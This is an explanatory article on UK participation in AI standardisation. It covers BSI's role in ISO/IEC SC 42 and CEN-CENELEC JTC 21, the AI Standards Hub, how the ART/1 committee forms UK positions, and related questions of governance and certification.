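# UK participation in international AI standards: the AI Standards Hub, BSI and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42

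## Who represents the UK in international AI standards

Most formal international standards for artificial intelligence (AI) come from one committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42). Each participating country has one national member, and the UK's is the British Standards Institution (BSI). The AI Standards Hub, another British body, began work in 2022 with government backing to get more people involved in AI standards. The two are easy to confuse because BSI is one of the Hub's partners, but the Hub has no seat or vote in SC 42.

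### What a standard is

A standard is a published document of agreed terms, requirements or guidance. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Some standards mainly define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, for example, defines AI concepts so that other documents can use terms consistently. Other standards set requirements that an auditor can check. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, assess its risks and audit itself. A certification body can then inspect the organisation and issue a certificate.

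Committees settle the text by consensus. *Formal AI Standardization*, a set of BSI slides (Jones and Tan, 2023), gives the ISO and IEC definition of the term: general agreement, with no important interest sustaining its opposition on a substantial issue, after a process that tries to consider all views and reconcile the arguments. A note to the definition adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity". A standard can therefore go ahead even if a country objected to a clause and failed to persuade the others.

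According to Jones and Tan, the UK adopts all European standards and most international ones as British Standards. For example, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management is published in the UK as BS ISO/IEC 23894:2023. Anyone in the UK who wants different wording therefore usually has to get it changed while the international draft is still open.

### ISO, IEC and their joint committee

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are non-governmental organisations in Geneva whose members are national bodies. IEC covers electrical and electronic technology, and ISO covers nearly everything else. Information technology falls under both, so they run a joint technical committee for it, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) says this is to avoid duplication and conflict between standards that many other committees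 build on.

In November 2025, JTC 1 had 47 participating members, 58 observing members and more than 4,500 experts. It had published over 3,600 standards and had more than 500 in development. Its best-known standards include the MPEG-4 video format and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025) counts 24 subcommittees. These do the detailed work, and SC 42 is the subcommittee for AI.

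Hundreds of industry consortia also write technical standards. According to the ISO/IEC JTC 1 plan, many new information technology standards start in these groups, partly because people think consortia are quicker and partly because most of them give their documents away. A seat in SC 42 therefore gives the UK a place in the main formal committee for AI, but not a say over every technical rule that AI developers end up following.

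### What SC 42 is and how much it produces

JTC 1 resolved to create SC 42 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok, and ISO gives 2017 as the creation date. The committee first met in Beijing in April 2018, and ISO and IEC finished ratifying it that May, according to the committee's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). Wael William Diab of the United States has chaired it from the start, and his current term runs to the end of 2027. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the US member, provides the secretariat, which handles the committee's administration.

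SC 42 runs JTC 1's programme of AI standards and advises other ISO and IEC committees working on applications of AI. Most of its standards are "horizontal", meaning that they apply across industries. A committee on medical devices or railways can build on them instead of, for example, defining a machine-learning model itself.

The committee has grown quickly. The earliest row below is from an archived copy of ISO's page from December 2020. The 2023 figures come from Jones and Tan, and the September 2025 figures come from the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plan.

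| Date | Participating members | Observing members | Published | In development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 31 | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| 2023 | 37 | 22 | 20 | 30 |
| September 2025 | 49 | 26 | 40 | 61 |

The figures in the last column may not be directly comparable, because the 2025 plan counts "active projects", which may include work at an earlier stage than the older figures do. The published total also combines different types of document. Of the eight documents that SC 42 added in the year to September 2025, four were full international standards, including ISO/IEC 42005 on assessing the impact of AI systems and ISO/IEC 42006 on the bodies that certify AI management systems. Two were technical specifications, which committees use when a subject is not yet settled enough for a full standard. The other two were technical reports, which inform readers and contain no requirements.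 By mid-2026 ISO credited the committee with 59 standards that contribute to the UN's development goals, so the published total has probably passed 40, though the 59 may include drafts.

More than 800 experts take part, and about 250 people attend each plenary, half of them remotely. Drafting happens in working groups. SC 42 has five of its own and shares six active ones with other committees. A convenor runs each group, and a shared group can have one from each parent committee. The plan's list of officers, which omits the partner's convenor for two of the shared groups, looks like this:

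| Group | Subject | Shared with | Convenors' countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1 | Foundational standards | – | Ireland |
| WG 2 | Data | – | United States |
| WG 3 | Trustworthiness | – | Ireland |
| WG 4 | Use cases and applications | – | Japan |
| WG 5 | Computational approaches | – | China |
| JWG 2 | Testing of AI systems | Software engineering committee | UK and UK |
| JWG 3 | Health informatics | Health informatics committee | Japan |
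| JWG 4 | Functional safety | Industrial control committee | Italy |
| JWG 5 | Natural language processing | Language and terminology committee | France and South Africa |
| JWG 6 | Conformity assessment schemes | Conformity assessment committee | Switzerland and Australia |
| JWG 7 | Financial systems | Financial services committee | Ireland and United States |

The UK provides both convenors of the group on testing, Adam Smith and Stuart Reid, and that group's remit has since widened beyond testing. The UK convenes none of SC 42's own five groups, while Ireland, a much smaller country, convenes two. The convenors do change, and a Canadian convened WG 1 as recently as November 2024 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

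### One country, one member, one vote

The members of SC 42 are national bodies. Each country has one member with one vote, whatever its population and however many experts it sends. Participating members have the right and the duty to vote on the committee's business, while observing members receive the papers and may comment without that duty. The UK is a participating member of SC 42 and of its parent committee, JTC 1, which lists the UK among the participating members at its São Paulo plenary in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

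The member is always a standards body. A ministry does not qualify simply by being part of the government, and companies and research institutes cannot be members. Some standards bodies are themselves state agencies, as China's is, so how closely the government is tied to the vote varies by country. A technology company with offices in several countries may have staff on each country's national committee, but it has no vote of its own. ISO/IEC JTC 1 tells anyone who wants to join to contact the ISO member or the IEC national committee in their country.

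International and regional organisations can also take part as liaisons, which lets them see documents and contribute to the work without voting. ISO lists 29 outside organisations in liaison with SC 42, including the European Commission, the OECD, Consumers International and the Partnership on AI. Liaisons can influence what SC 42 works on. For example, the OECD proposed a project that is now part of its programme, according to the ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 plan. Neither the AI Standards Hub nor the Alan Turing Institute, which led the Hub's pilot, is on ISO's list.

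### Why BSI holds the UK's seat

BSI dates from 1901 and describes itself as the world's first national standards body. Its Royal Charter, a formal grant from the Crown, gives it the purpose of improving products, services and systems by enabling people to create standards and encouraging their use. The government also appoints BSI as the National Standards Body, a role in which it represents the UK at ISO, IEC and the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. Some countries send different bodies to ISO and IEC, but BSI represents the UK at both, so no other British organisation has a claim to represent the UK in JTC 1.

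The government appoints BSI, but BSI is not part of government. Civil servants can join its committees and ministers can say what they would like a standard to contain, but BSI casts the vote. Expert committees, rather than BSI's staff, decide the technical content, according to slides by Jones and Tan, who put the number of British experts at 9,000 across all subjects in 2023. The expert committee for AI is ART/1, which settles the UK position on the work of SC 42 and its European counterpart, JTC 21.

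BSI also sells certificates against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard from the committee in which it represents the UK. In January 2026 the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of certifiers, accredited BSI to certify AI management systems. The trade association BMTA reported that this was the first such accreditation in the world. Accreditation provides an outside check on the quality of BSI's certification, but it does not address the more general worry that a standards body with a certification business gains when standards are certifiable.

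### The AI Standards Hub

The Hub came out of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan the government published in September 2021. On 12 January 2022 ministers announced a pilot in *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead it, with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). Chris Philp, the minister for technology, wanted the UK to lead the world in developing AI standards. The pilot's tasks were more modest: gather information about standards in one accessible place, bring people together, produce training and guidance, and explore working with similar initiatives abroad. None of these tasks required a vote, and the announcement did not change BSI's role at ISO and IEC.

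The Hub formally launched in October 2022. Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub* reported that by then it had an online platform with information on standards projects and policy, and some features for users to talk to one another.

Each of the Hub's founding partners brought something the others lacked. The Turing had researchers and a network across universities, industry and the public sector. BSI had direct experience of the standards process and international connections. NPL, the country's metrology institute, maintains the national measurement standards and is interested in whether claims about an AI system's performance rest on sound, repeatable measurement. NPL, which still calls itself a founding partner of the Hub, has since taken that interest further with plans for a Centre for AI Measurement.

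The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport and the Office for AI were the Hub's first government backers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) took over digital policy in 2023 and now supports the Hub. DSIT also leads the government's strategy on digital technical standards, so it has views about where the UK should focus, but it has to pursue them through BSI's committees and persuasion.

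The AI Standards Hub divides its work into four pillars:

- The observatory is a set of searchable online libraries. The main one is a database of AI standards, both published and in draft, from many standards organisations; others cover laws, strategies and policy documents.
- Community and collaboration covers workshops, events and online forums where people from different sectors can compare priorities.
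- Knowledge and training teaches how committees work and how to read and use a published standard, online and in person.
- Research and analysis includes surveys of the field, studies of gaps in existing standards, and policy recommendations.

The Hub aims in particular at groups that standards committees have tended to lack, such as civil society organisations and small businesses.

It is slightly unclear whether UKAS now belongs to the partnership. The Hub's 2026 page still defines the Hub as a partnership of the Turing, BSI and NPL, supported by DSIT. The same page presents UKAS under the heading for the organisations behind the Hub, but does not call it a partner or state its exact relation to the Hub. The UKAS chief executive, Matt Gantley, was among the speakers for the Hub's 2026 summit. UKAS would be a natural addition, because the usefulness of a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 depends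 on the certificates issued against it.

The Turing has changed more than the partnership has. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, now head of the institute, argues that the UK needs its own AI to avoid depending on foreign systems that others could cut off. In late November, an academic review found the institute on the right trajectory after a turbulent period, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). National self-reliance is a different emphasis from common international rules, although a country can want both. If the Turing's priorities shifted away from standards, the Hub would be at risk because the Turing was its original lead, but BSI's seat in SC 42 would be unaffected.

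### Membership, decision and preparation

A researcher at a British university might think that an SC 42 draft on bias in machine learning recommends a flawed test. She can use the Hub's database to find the draft and the committee responsible for it, and the Hub's training to learn how to write a useful comment. She may also meet others with the same complaint at a workshop. But none of this gets her comment to SC 42. To do that, she has to join ART/1 or persuade one of its members. If ART/1 agrees with her, her objection becomes part of the UK position, and BSI submits the comment and casts the vote. Otherwise, the UK votes the other way, even if many people at the Hub's events agreed with her.

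The same holds for the Hub's partners. A Turing or NPL scientist who wants to change a draft goes through ART/1 like anyone else, and BSI's membership of the partnership gives the Hub no share in BSI's vote. Oxford Information Labs' *AI Standards Hub Pilot Evaluation Report* (2023) described the Hub as "a signposting and learning tool". That is about right, since the Hub influences international standards only through people it has prepared who go on to take part.

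## How ART/1 forms the UK position and takes it to SC 42

ART/1 is a mirror committee, a national committee that follows an international one and decides its country's comments and votes. Under BSI's rulebook for its committees, *A standard for standards* (2021), a mirror committee picks the UK's delegates to international meetings, reviews public comments on drafts, compiles the UK's comments and advises BSI how to vote. ART/1 can also write purely British standards.

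### One draft, stage by stage

ISO/IEC 42006 is a useful draft to follow because most of its dates are public. It sets rules for the firms that audit AI management systems and certify them against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC published it in 2025 as *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*. The early dates below come from the AI Standards Hub's database.

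| Stage | What ART/1 can do | ISO/IEC 42006 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Approve a UK proposal; settle the UK vote on any country's proposal | January 2023 |
| Working draft | Nominate experts to write it | Between January and October 2023 |
| Committee draft | Send UK comments | Between January and October 2023 |
| Public comment | Review public responses; send UK comments and settle the UK vote | From October 2023 |
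| Final ballot | Settle a yes or no vote | Text dated January 2025 |
| Publication | Nothing | July 2025 |
| Adoption as a British Standard | Advise BSI; explain any concerns in a foreword | July 2025 |

Anyone in the UK, including a private individual, can propose an international standard. The proposer must show a broad need for it and likely support from a range of interests. BSI checks whether it overlaps with existing standards and whether there are enough people and money to finish the work. ART/1 must approve the proposal before it goes abroad. The member countries then vote on whether the standard is wanted and feasible.

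Members can disagree in these early votes. In 2024, SC 42's members voted on whether to launch a proposal on managing the risks of generative AI, with 23 in favour, 6 against and 11 abstaining (Filip, 2024, *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*). David Filip, who convened the committee's working group on trustworthiness, put the support at 79.3%, excluding abstentions. What appears to be the same project was still being drafted in June 2026.

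Once a project is approved, a working group writes the text. ART/1 has no vote at this point, so its influence depends on the experts it has nominated and how much work they do. The workload can be heavy. Filip's group held 41 teleconferences between April and October 2024. It also cancelled two meetings on the robustness of neural networks because nobody had contributed enough to discuss. An expert who arrives with finished text therefore has a good chance of getting it accepted. *ISO IEC SC42* (Sankaran, 2024), an Indian expert's account of the April 2024 meetings in Seoul, describes how a working group accepted his two subsections on ethical concerns without changes.

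The working group's text then becomes a committee draft, and national bodies comment on it. ART/1 compiles the UK's comments. The working group goes through every country's comments in dedicated meetings, which can take a long time. For example, a specification on explaining machine-learning models was due at the end of 2023. By October 2024 the working group had resolved the comments "with strong consensus", as Filip reported, but still had to make the changes and fix editorial problems. BSI published the UK edition in September 2025.

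When the draft is mature, each country opens it to public comment. BSI normally allows at least 60 days, the minimum under World Trade Organization rules. It published the draft of ISO/IEC 42006 for comment on 25 October 2023, for example. Public comment is the only formal way for people outside the committee who have no ally on it to influence the draft. ART/1 has to consider their comments but can reject them, and BSI may withhold comments that are offensive, vexatious or part of a campaign by a vested interest. ART/1 uses the responses to write the UK's comments and decide how to vote on whether the draft should go forward.

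The final ballot is shorter, and countries vote yes or no. They are not supposed to raise new technical points, and a country that votes no has to give a technical reason. An objection that ART/1 leaves until this stage is therefore probably too late. The UK can also be outvoted. BSI acknowledges that the voting sometimes overrides a strongly held national position, though it considers the thresholds high enough to keep most standards close to consensus.

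ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025, two and a half years after the first date in the database and a year later than the date Jones and Tan listed in 2023. That is slow but not unusual, since BSI thinks a standard can rarely be finished in under a year and should rarely take more than three.

BSI has no duty to adopt international standards, but its policy is to adopt all of them unless it has a sound reason not to, and it consults the mirror committee first. If ART/1 has concerns about a standard, it can explain them in a national foreword and advise British users on how to apply the standard, but it cannot alter the text. BSI announced the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006 on 21 July 2025.

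### Experts and delegates

The UK's delegates speak for the country at SC 42 meetings, but other British attendees may not. ART/1 usually chooses the delegation to a formal committee meeting and gives it a brief. Delegates should follow the brief, but may depart from it if they can defend the decision afterwards. A national delegation seldom has more than three people, and often only one can afford to go.

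Experts in working groups take part in a personal capacity. ART/1 chooses them mainly for their knowledge of the subject, and BSI does not permit them to represent any interest group. Those who do not already belong to ART/1 become co-opted members for the length of the project.

It is less clear how far an expert can set nationality aside. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, wrote that work in these groups should be purely technical and should disregard national interests. BSI's rules do not go that far. They require experts to take a brief from the mirror committee first, including any position that the UK wants the draft to reflect, and to report back afterwards. Still, an expert in a working group can influence the draft only through argument. The expert's agreement does not commit the UK, so ART/1 could still vote against a compromise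 that a British expert had accepted.

### How ART/1 agrees on a position

ART/1 decides by consensus, as ISO and IEC define it, rather than by vote. The chair must stay impartial and judge whether consensus exists. A member who sustains a fundamental objection and supports it with sound arguments can expect the others to take it seriously, but the committee may overrule a trivial objection. If nobody raises and sustains a fundamental objection by the deadline, BSI assumes consensus.

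If ART/1's members cannot agree on an international draft before the ballot closes, the UK formally abstains. A determined minority can therefore stop the UK from voting yes, but cannot make it vote no. For example, if industry members want to approve a draft but consumer representatives think its test for bias is worthless, the consumer representatives can force an abstention by holding out. For a purely British standard, BSI could let the argument continue and, if necessary, cancel the project.

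A committee meeting needs only three members, not counting the chair and BSI's staff, and its decisions bind the whole committee. Members who cannot attend may send written comments, and committees settle much of their business by correspondence. But the UK position on an obscure draft may in practice be the view of the few members who read it.

### Who sits on ART/1

Applicants choose a committee on BSI's website, fill in a survey and upload a CV. The role is unpaid. Under BSI's committee member policy, an applicant must have relevant expertise and there must be a suitable vacancy. BSI may ask the chair or the committee for a view. No one is entitled to a seat, and BSI alone makes the final decision, without having to give reasons for a refusal.

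Most members of a BSI committee represent a "nominating organisation", such as a trade association, professional body, university, government department, trade union or charity. BSI can also admit individuals and companies if it thinks they would help the work without upsetting the committee's balance. Observers can attend, see the papers and comment, but they take no part in decisions.

Jones and Tan counted 118 experts on ART/1 in 2023 and described the membership as growing. Their chart divides the members into nine categories: academic and research institutions, consultancies, government, individual experts, large companies, small and medium-sized companies, non-profits, trade and professional associations, and others. The largest category held only 24% of the members, but businesses and their advisers fall into at least four of the nine, so together they could make up a majority. The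 chart has no separate category for consumer groups or trade unions, although BSI recognises both as interests that a committee may need.

BSI appoints the chair of ART/1, with the approval of the policy committee that oversees all BSI's standards work. ART/1 does not hold an election, and BSI does not have to follow its opinion of the candidates. A term lasts up to three years, and chairs commonly serve no more than two terms. A member who becomes chair normally has to stop representing an organisation. BSI keeps members' names confidential to protect them from lobbying, and its page for ART/1 does not name the chair. Members can publicise their own involvement, as the deputy chair, Adam Leon Smith, has done.

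The workload is heavy. In June 2026, BSI's *ART/1* listed 110 items in progress, 45 published and 12 withdrawn, including British editions that European ones have replaced. The 110 items in progress cover European and British work as well as SC 42's, and some have hardly moved. A proposal on AI system logging, for example, had been at the first stage since April 2023. Even so, 110 items is almost one for every expert counted in 2023, and most members have another job, so few of them can be following more than a small part of the programme.

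### What an editorship proves

British people hold positions in SC 42, and Smith is the best example. He chairs the AIQI Consortium, which promotes the use of standards, testing and accreditation for responsible AI. According to the consortium's *Consortium Chair and Vice-Chair*, he has led four SC 42 projects as editor and two as convenor of the joint group on testing. Filip lists him as editor of a 2021 report on bias in AI systems, a 2023 standard on the quality of AI systems, and a later specification on treating unwanted bias.

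An editor looks after the text and writes in the changes that the group has agreed. This gives him some power, because he often suggests the wording that settles a dispute and knows the draft better than almost anyone else. But much of the job is handling other people's contributions. In Seoul, for example, Sankaran asked Smith, the British convenor, how to refine an Indian contribution he had submitted on explaining image classifiers.

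Editorships are also common and temporary. Filip's report lists ten editors for the trustworthiness group's projects in October 2024, including Smith. By then, work on the second edition of the quality standard had begun under a different editor. When the bias specification passed its last ballot, 28 members voted for it, one voted against and 11 abstained. This broad support suggests a competent editor, but it is not evidence that the UK won an argument, because the same text might have passed without the UK's comments.

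To show that a UK position prevailed, a researcher would want the UK's comment, the draft before and after it, and some sign that other countries wanted something else. Almost none of this is public. BSI's committees meet in private, and members are not allowed to report one another's views or circulate drafts that are not out for public comment. Anyone can ask BSI for a note of a committee's decisions, but BSI can withhold sensitive papers such as briefings, which are most likely to record what the UK wanted.

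The UK's influence on ISO/IEC 42006 is also hard to establish. In 2023, while the standard was still in draft, Jones and Tan wrote that the UK "leads on key development areas" and gave it as their example. When the standard was published, BSI (2025) claimed less, saying only that it had "convened UK experts who contributed" to the work. The published text credits SC 42 as a whole and names no country or editor. The two claims are compatible, because the UK could have led the drafting of a text that many countries shaped. It is reasonable to believe that British experts had a substantial part in the standard, but it is not known which clauses would be different without them.

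### BSI as organiser and certifier

ISO/IEC 42006 also raises a question about BSI's impartiality, because BSI both runs ART/1 and sells certificates against ISO/IEC 42001. The standard sets rules for the bodies that sell those certificates. It covers auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and, in a mandatory annex, audit time, which presumably affects what a certifier can charge. *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems*, BSI's sales page for the British edition, tells certifiers that they now need to comply with it. BSI had certified clients, including KPMG Australia, before the standard appeared. A certifier in that position could gain from rules that suit its own way of working or keep out cheaper rivals.

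BSI has several safeguards against this:

- Staff who work on its national standards role cannot be decision-making members of a committee without written consent from the Director of Standards.
- Committee members have to declare conflicts of interest, and the minutes record them.
- Committees may not write a British Standard explicitly to support one particular certification scheme.
- A standard cannot normally make compliance depend on an outside certificate. Exceptions need approval from BSI's policy committee.
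- BSI aims to stop any one type of interest from dominating a committee.

BSI describes certification as "wholly independent of the standards-making process". However, the first safeguard has a large gap. A note to the rule exempts employees of BSI's certification business, so they can sit on a committee and take part in its decisions. There is a case for allowing this, since testing and certification bodies are one of the interests that BSI's committees recognise, they know how audits work, and it would be odd to admit BSI's competitors while excluding BSI. But it means that the certification business, though a separate part of BSI, is not kept out of standards-making.

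BSI also enforces most of these rules itself. Its national role rests on a memorandum with the government, updated in October 2024, and has no statutory backing (BSI, 2024). UKAS accreditation covers how BSI audits its clients, but not how it runs ART/1.

SC 42 itself is probably the better protection, because the UK had one vote among about forty while the committee was writing ISO/IEC 42006, and other countries' experts would have had to accept any clause that favoured BSI. None of this shows that BSI's commercial interests affected the standard. But the deliberations are private, so outsiders have to take the separation largely on trust. BSI could ease the worry by publishing which of its committees include its own certification staff.

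### The AI Security Institute's absence

Another complaint is that the government's own AI experts are mostly absent from SC 42. The UK's AI Security Institute, known as the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Fort argued in 2024 that the engagement of AI safety institutes in SC 42 had "largely been omitted so far". On this view, national standards bodies mostly lack deep AI expertise and depend on whoever takes part from their own country, which leaves them open to capture by industry. A safety institute could provide technical knowledge and represent the public interest, either by advising the national body or by having a staff member nominated to a working group.

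In the UK, the claim about expertise applies better to BSI's staff than to ART/1, whose members have a combined 1,100 years of AI experience, according to Jones and Tan. But few people outside the AI companies have tested frontier models as the Institute has, so Fort's suggestion would fill a gap.

There is little sign that the Institute has taken it up. The OECD's policy database lists SC 42 among the channels through which the Institute contributes to standards, but gives no project, person or date. Asked in a March 2026 parliamentary question what it was doing to strengthen the Institute's support for international standards setting, the government cited the Institute's agreements with its American and Singaporean counterparts and its role as coordinator of an international network on AI measurement, but did not mention SC 42, ISO or BSI (Lloyd, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). The UK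 Government's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), a strategy for digital standards published that June, has an annex of relevant British organisations that includes the Alan Turing Institute, NPL and the National Cyber Security Centre, but not the AI Security Institute.

Some of the Institute's staff may still sit on ART/1 or comment through DSIT, its parent department. BSI discloses which organisations a committee represents, so asking BSI could settle whether the Institute has a seat.

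The Institute may also have decided that its time is better spent elsewhere. Fort regarded SC 42 as the easiest route for safety institutes but also the slowest, and suggested that like-minded institutes could agree on methods among themselves and submit them to SC 42 later. The measurement network could come to do this. That would suit a field in which a project on generative AI risks can take well over a year to get from its first ballot to a finished draft. But SC 42 is writing its standards on testing and risk now, and ART/1 has to form the UK's view of them without much visible help from the Institute, the public body that knows most about testing frontier models.

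## How the UK takes part in European AI standards after Brexit

ART/1 also settles the UK position in a second committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which writes European AI standards. BSI stayed a member of CEN and CENELEC, the organisations that run JTC 21, when the UK left the EU, so British experts can help draft these standards and BSI can vote on them. But if the European Commission has requested a standard, the members from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, make the final decision. BSI then usually has to publish the standard as a British Standard, even if BSI voted against it.

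### Why BSI is still a member

CEN and CENELEC are roughly the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Both are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, so membership has never depended only on being in the EU. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists members from 34 countries: the 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, Serbia, North Macedonia, Türkiye and the UK.

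After the 2016 referendum, BSI argued that Brexit should not, in principle, affect its membership, because CEN and CENELEC were outside the EU's institutions. In fact, they had to change their rules to keep it. KAN's *New CEN and CENELEC membership concept*, a summary from a German commission on workplace safety standards, explains that BSI no longer met the membership requirements. CEN and CENELEC gave it until the end of 2021 and created three types of member:

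- Blue-type members come from EEA countries.
- Red-type members come from EU candidate countries, or from countries like Switzerland that are in the European Free Trade Association but not the EEA.
- Yellow-type members come from countries that have an agreement with the EU on regulatory convergence and compatibility with the essential rules supporting the single market.

BSI is a yellow-type member of CEN and CENELEC, and the UK is the only country with this type of membership on the 2024 list. BSI first had to pass an audit of its compliance with the new rules, according to SATRA's *BSI continues its membership of CEN and CENELEC*. The members then voted "overwhelmingly" to confirm BSI's membership from 1 January 2022, as BSI (2021) announced.

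BSI kept nearly all of its role in CEN and CENELEC committees. According to BMTA's *BSI continues membership of CEN and CENELEC* (2022), it can still send experts, propose new standards and apply to run committees. It also kept its seat on the Technical Boards, which control the programme of work, though its representation in the governing bodies changed.

### JTC 21 and the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, states many of its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that fill in the detail, and JTC 21 writes them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it accurately reflects the law. A company that complies with a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the legal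 requirements the standard covers.

The work has run late, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. This probably made it harder for a British newcomer to influence those drafts.

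The first standard to appear was EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI published the British edition on 23 July and claimed in its announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), that the standard already provided a presumption of conformity. This was premature because the Commission had not yet cited the standard, as BSI (2026) had noted in webinar slides two days earlier.

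Other standards for the Act were still drafts in mid-2026, including prEN 18229-1 on logging and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity. BSI issued the UK draft of a third, on risk management, in May. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone the obligations for high-risk systems, which gives companies longer to prepare. The Act will now take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

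Most people outside the committees cannot follow this drafting because CEN and CENELEC tell members not to share working documents with anyone not involved in the work. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, British experts on ART/1 have access that most of the companies and campaigners affected by the Act lack.

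### How BSI can influence a draft

BSI takes part in JTC 21 much as it does in SC 42, by sending experts to working groups and delegates to committee meetings. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), at least five members must commit to working on a new project. When the draft is ready, members have 12 weeks to collect public comments and vote in the Enquiry. They then have eight weeks to approve or reject the final text in the Formal Vote.

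JTC 21 can skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote is positive and the committee accepts no technical changes. A British company that waits for the final text before objecting may therefore find there is no second vote.

SC 42 gives every country the same vote, but CEN also takes population into account. A CEN standard passes if at least 55% of the members voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. This favours the UK, which is one of the most populous members. CENELEC uses different weights.

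### Who decides on standards the Commission requests

The UK's population counts for much less when the Commission has requested the standard. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2480* (2022), only representatives of "national standardisation bodies" may decide whether to:

- accept or refuse the Commission's request;
- start the projects needed to fulfil it;
- adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards.

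The operative article does not mention the EEA or exclude the UK by name, but the preamble makes the meaning clear. It distinguishes national standardisation bodies from the standards organisations of other countries, such as BSI, even where those countries have an agreement on regulatory convergence. It also states that participation by these other organisations should not prevent a decision that EU and EEA bodies support. The regulation therefore reserves the three decisions for EU and EEA bodies, but it does not stop BSI's experts from drafting or commenting.

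CEN and CENELEC had to comply, because the Commission may only send requests to organisations that follow the rule. But they still let BSI vote. Since 10 July 2023 they have counted the votes on requested standards twice, once for all members and once for blue-type members only. The results for a European standard are as follows:

| All members | Blue-type members | Result | Must BSI adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
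| For | For | Approved | Yes |
| Against | For | Approved | Only if BSI voted for it |
| For | Against | Pending | Yes, if later approved |
| Against | Against | Rejected | No |

If the result is pending, the committee discusses the disagreement and advises the Technical Board. BSI's delegate can take part when the board seeks consensus. If the board can't reach it, the blue-type members decide by a weighted vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*.

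The UK's vote could matter in a close case. Suppose that blue-type members with 60% of the EEA's population support a draft. The blue-type count fails because the threshold is 65%. But if the UK and the four red-type members all vote in favour, support across all members rises to about 71% of the population, and the draft goes to the Technical Board for discussion instead of failing immediately. The blue-type members can still reject it.

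Voting against a standard is also unlikely to free BSI from adopting it. The blue-type members' countries have about 73% of the total population, so if those members all vote in favour, the standard passes both counts and BSI has to adopt it, even if every other member opposes it.

The regulation requires that EU and EEA bodies take these decisions "exclusively". Whether the arrangement meets this requirement is debatable, because BSI votes and its delegate helps seek consensus. But the EU and EEA bodies can always insist on deciding for themselves, so the arrangement probably fulfils the regulation's purpose in substance.

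### Why BSI withdrew its first editions of ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001

BSI has a stronger duty to adopt European standards than international ones. It adopts most ISO and IEC standards as a matter of policy, but it has agreed with CEN and CENELEC to adopt European standards and withdraw any British ones that conflict with them. It normally has six months to do so, and it cannot change the technical content or restrict how people use the standard. The duty does not cover European technical specifications, which can coexist with conflicting national standards.

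In February 2023, for example, BSI published ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risks, as BS ISO/IEC 23894:2023. A year later CEN approved the same text as a European standard "without any modification", and the UK had until August 2024 to adopt it. BSI renumbered its edition BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024, with "EN" marking it as a European standard. BSI marked the old edition "withdrawn" on its website on 12 June 2024, but all of the guidance remained available in the new one.

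The same explanation applies to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard. The European edition is dated 18 March 2026, according to Standards.ie's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). A week later BSI issued BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 and withdrew BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023. BSI states on its sales page, *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), that there are "no technical differences" between the two and that anyone who bought the new one in error can ask about a refund. Organisations already certified to the 2023 text should not need to change anything because of the new number.

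BSI has also replaced its editions of several standards on data quality:

| International standard | First British edition | Withdrawn | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | BS ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | June 2024 | BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 |
| ISO/IEC 5259-1 | BS ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024 | June 2025 | BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025 |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | BS ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024 | June 2025 | BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 |
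| ISO/IEC 42001 | BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | March 2026 | BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 |

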